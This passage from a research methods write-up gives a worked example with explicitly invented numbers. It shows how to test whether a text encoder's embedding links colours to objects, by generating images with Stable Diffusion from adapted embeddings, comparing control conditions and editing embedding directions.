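### A worked example with invented numbers

All the results below are invented. Each condition has 200 pairs, or 400 pictures, from Stable Diffusion 2.1:

| Condition | Pictures right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Native encoder | 338 (84.5%) | 150 (75%) |
| Target encoder | 260 (65%) | 96 (48%) |
| Ordered words | 200 (50%) | 60 (30%) |
| Untrained encoder | 130 (32.5%) | 22 (11%) |
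| Unordered words | 170 (42.5%) | 0 |
| Shuffled captions | 3 (0.8%) | 0 |
| Constant | 2 (0.5%) | 0 |

Pairs matter because more than four in ten of the pictures generated from unordered words are right, even though the vectors for those words contain no information about which colour goes with which object.

An approximate 95% interval for the target encoder's score is

0.48 ± 1.96 · √(0.48 · 0.52 / 200) = 0.48 ± 0.07

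or 41% to 55%. Suppose the human sample gives s = 0.94 and f = 0.03. The corrected score is then (0.48 − 0.03) / (0.94 − 0.03), or about 49%, so scoring mistakes hardly affect the result.

The most informative comparison is with the ordered words. Both conditions use the same pairs and seeds, so only pairs where they differ affect the gap. Say the target encoder alone is right on 52 pairs and the ordered words alone on 16. The difference is (52 − 16) / 200 = 18 points, with a standard error of

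√(52 + 16 − 36² / 200) / 200 = 0.039

The interval runs from about 10 to 26 points, but it is probably somewhat too narrow because the same 12 objects recur throughout the test. Narayanan had a similar problem with 16 summaries of each article, and calculated the intervals by resampling whole articles. The researcher could likewise resample whole combinations of objects, such as all the pairs with a cube and a sphere.

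The ordered-words control might also do badly because its vectors are too unusual for a U-Net. Suppose the right two objects and two colours appear, with either colour on either object, in 85% of the control's pictures and 88% of the target's. Then the U-Net can evidently use the control's vectors, and the control does worse at linking the colours to the objects.

In a hypothetical test with Stable Diffusion 3.5, the native encoder gets 84% of pairs right, the target encoder 62% and the ordered words 59%. The target encoder's success would then not be limited to the first generator, but its advantage over word order would nearly disappear, as one would expect if the transformer can link the words itself. The evidence for anything beyond word order would come from a single generator, so it would be worth repeating the test on another U-Net, such as Stable Diffusion XL.

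Other results would support other conclusions. The first row repeats the example, and every figure is the percentage of pairs right with the main generator:

| Native | Target | Ordered words | Untrained | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 48 | 30 | 11 | The embedding links colours to objects in a form that a linear map can pass on |
| 75 | 48 | 47 | 11 | The embedding keeps the words and their order, and the generator may do the linking |
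| 75 | 48 | 30 | 46 | The encoder's training adds little to what its architecture provides |
| 14 | 9 | 8 | 7 | The generator can't draw the scenes, so the test says almost nothing about the encoder |
| 75 | 3 | 2 | 2 | No evidence that the embedding links colours to objects |

The pictures behind the last row could still look excellent. For example, 95% of the target's pictures might show two sharp, well-lit objects of the right kinds, one in each of the requested colours, while 48% have the colours on the right objects. Those 192 correct pictures would be more than enough for a persuasive figure in a paper. But the probe has failed, because the generator draws nearly the same scene for both captions of a pair, so one of the two is usually wrong. The researcher would have to test the embedding and the adapter's output separately to find out where the link between colour and object was lost.

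### Changing the colours inside the embedding

If the researcher gets the results in the first row, the pictures follow the captions, but this doesn't identify what in the embedding controls the colours. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about classifiers, which can show that a model's vectors contain the order of objects but not that the order affects its answer. The study therefore swapped vectors from the left and right of an image to see whether the answer changed. The researcher can run a similar test with a picture probe by editing the embedding.

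Take the average embedding of all training captions with a red cube and something blue, and subtract the average for those with a blue cube and something red. Call the result d_cube, calculate d_sphere in the same way, and let

d = d_cube − d_sphere

The training set includes the twins and both word orders, so the separate effects of the words and their positions cancel out. If the encoder records only the words and their order, d is zero. A clearly non-zero d is further evidence that the encoder itself has combined colour and object.

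Let h be the embedding of "a red cube and a blue sphere" and m the midpoint between it and its twin's embedding. The share of d to change is

k = (h − m) · d / (d · d)

Subtracting kd from the embedding h moves it to the midpoint along d, which removes the colour link along this direction. Subtracting 2kd moves it equally far to the other side, which swaps the link. The researcher passes both edited embeddings through the adapter without retraining it, and generates pictures with the original seed. Since the adapter is linear, the swap changes the prompt by exactly −2kWd. If Wd is close to zero, the adapter has discarded the direction and the edits can't change the picture.

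The swap should produce a blue cube and a red sphere, with the shapes, positions and background unchanged. Almost any change to a prompt alters a picture slightly, so the researcher also makes edits of the same size in random directions for comparison. In the invented example, the swap reverses the colours in 146 of the 192 pictures from pairs that were right, and random edits reverse them in five. The objects stay the same in 181 of the swapped pictures. This would be good evidence that d controls the colours and little else. If the cube often turned into a ball, d would also contain information about shape.

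Evidence suggests that a generator can respond to such precise edits. *Continuous, Subject-Specific Attribute Control in T2I Models by Identifying Semantic Directions* (2024) found directions in CLIP's token vectors that change an attribute of one chosen subject. But side effects are common, and *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) reports that removing one concept from a generator by least squares also damaged others, particularly related ones. This is another reason to use every colour equally often with every object.

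A single direction may not capture the whole link between the vectors and a property. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for removing everything about the property that a linear classifier could use, while changing the vectors as little as possible. It makes the covariance between the edited vectors and the property's label zero. *MidSteer* (2026) extends the idea to swapping, where the covariance changes sign but keeps its size.

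Even after this removal, the colours may stay on the right objects. The generator is nonlinear, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns that nonlinear models can still recover a property after linear removal. The generator could also use word order, which remains after d is removed. To test whether it does, the researcher can also apply the removal to the ordered-words part of the embedding. If the colours then land on the right objects only as often as with the unordered words, the generator had been relying on word order.
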